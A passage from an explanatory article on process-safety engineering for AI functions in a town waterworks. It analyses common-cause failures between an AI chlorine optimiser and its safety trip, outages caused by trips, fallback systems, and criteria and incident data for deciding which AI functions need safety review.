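That is six times as many. The obvious response is to buy a better trip, but it doesn't help much:

| Share of causes that also disable the trip | Overdoses a year if the trip otherwise fails 1 time in 100 | If it otherwise fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 0.0011 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.0051 |
| 10% | 0.011 | 0.010 |

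With a 5% share, making the trip ten times as reliable would prevent only about one in seven of the remaining overdoses, far fewer than moving one sample pipe would. The 5% is an assumption and could be much too high for a well-separated trip, but even 1% doubles the frequency of overdoses.

The upstream AI would still matter even if the separation were perfect. If A makes dangerous overdoses ten times as frequent, as the hazard review supposed, ten times as many will get past even a fully independent trip. Optimisers may well increase how often a trip has to act, because savings often come from running closer to a limit. Evonik, a German chemical company, explains in a November 2026 article that plants often keep a margin to ensure product quality, which uses more energy. Its software recommends settings that balance quality against energy use, and steam use has fallen by about 6%. Those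 margins protect quality, and an operator makes the final decision. But a closed-loop optimiser that treated a safety margin the same way would rely on the trip more often than the plant's engineers had assumed.

### A trip that works is still an outage

On the figures above, a fully independent trip stops 99 overdoses for every one it misses. Each of those 99 stops prevents poisoning but also shuts off the chlorine.

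If the main pumps keep running, the waterworks then sends undisinfected water up to the reservoir. If the chlorine relay stops the pumps, the reservoir begins to empty, and on a hot morning the taps can run dry even though every device has worked as designed.

A safety trip can cause an outage as well as prevent an accident, so continuity of service needs its own map that includes trips in both roles. The map should record how long a restart takes, who can authorise it, and whether the AI fault that caused the first trip will cause another. A solvent plant may be able to accept a few more shutdowns for the sake of safety, but a town's only waterworks can't accept many.

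### Services with nowhere safe to stop

A chemical reactor can often be left safely in a state where it is cool, at low pressure and with the feed closed. Much of the power grid, water supply and traffic control has no equivalent state, because people depend on the service continuing. CISA and its partners note that each sector has its own safety states and procedures, so an argument about safety systems that holds for a refinery may not hold for a grid.

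Disconnecting a power line protects the line but pushes its load onto others. In the North American blackout of August 2003, protective relays disconnected one line or generator after another, mostly as designed, and about 50 million people lost power. Traffic lights that fall back to flashing red prevent crossing streams of cars from getting a green light at the same time, but the junction may jam and delay an ambulance. Shutting off a town's water removes the risk of a chlorine overdose but leaves the fire hydrants dry, and the loss of pressure can let dirty groundwater leak into the pipes.

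For these services, the best protection is usually another way to keep running, such as the chemist's table that staff can use in place of A. The fallback needs the same scrutiny as a trip. If the works replaced the printed table with a program that reads A's thermometer, a stuck thermometer would make the fallback's dose wrong too.

### When an operator can leave an AI function off the safety map

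The argument for checking only the boundary is sound where its premise is true. An operator who wants to leave an upstream AI function off the safety map should be able to show five things:

1. **A protection exists for every dangerous state the function can cause,** it acts in time, and the state it moves the plant to is itself safe.
2. **The protection shares nothing with the function that could disable both.** The check should include sensors, sample pipes, power supplies, networks, valves and the technician's calibration fluid.
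3. **No AI output can change the protection's limit, program, bypass or test date,** either directly or through someone who follows its advice.
4. **The protection works now.** The evidence should be a recent test of the whole chain, from the sensor to the valve, with every bypass removed.
5. **The function doesn't make the protection act more often than the plant's calculations assume.** Somebody has to keep count.

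To show the second and third, someone has to trace the AI's routes to the trip, so the operator still needs a map, although a much smaller one. The operator can start at each trip, work outwards, and stop at a physical limit such as the small dosing pumps.

All five functions at the works fail at least one test as things stand:

| Function | What a trip covers | Why it stays on the safety map |
|---|---|---|
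| A, chlorine optimiser | Overdosing | No trip responds to underdosing in cold water |
| B, demand forecast | The brief overdose when a main pump stops | The schedule can start a main pump without chlorine |
| C, pump failure prediction | An overheating bearing | C's advice can delay the test of that very trip |
| D, alarm assistant | An overdose that D fails to mention | It can recommend pumping without chlorine and can hide a bypass |
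| E, security tool | An overdose while the controller is cut off | It can leave the chlorine tank to run empty unseen |

A could come off the safety map, but the works would first have to add the cold-water minimum that the STPA team recommended and confirm that the two analysers have separate sample pipes. A's mistakes would then mostly cost money. A would stay on the continuity map, because an overdose that trips the chlorine feed can still interrupt the supply.

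### The incident data that would settle it

The most useful number would be the share of AI errors that also disable the protection against them, but nobody seems to have measured it. To measure it, a company would have to examine each case in which an AI output pushed a process to its trip point, and record whether the trip worked, whether the same fault had also affected the trip, and how long the service was down.

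If none of 59 such cases involved a shared failure, the company could be 95% confident that the share was below 5%. Showing that it was below 1% would take 299 cases without a shared failure. At 0.1 cases per site each year, 100 sites would need about six years to collect 59 cases and thirty to collect 299, so companies would have to pool their records. They could speed this up by testing the trip whenever an AI output hits one of its ordinary limits, before anything dangerous happens.

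A share below 1% would largely justify checking only the boundary, at least for accidents that a trip can stop, but a share of 5% or more would mean that this approach misses most of the risk. The outage times would show how much those trips harm the public.

Most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why, according to an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). Human records can also be incomplete. At Buncefield, faults were so regular that staff had given up logging them, according to IChemE.
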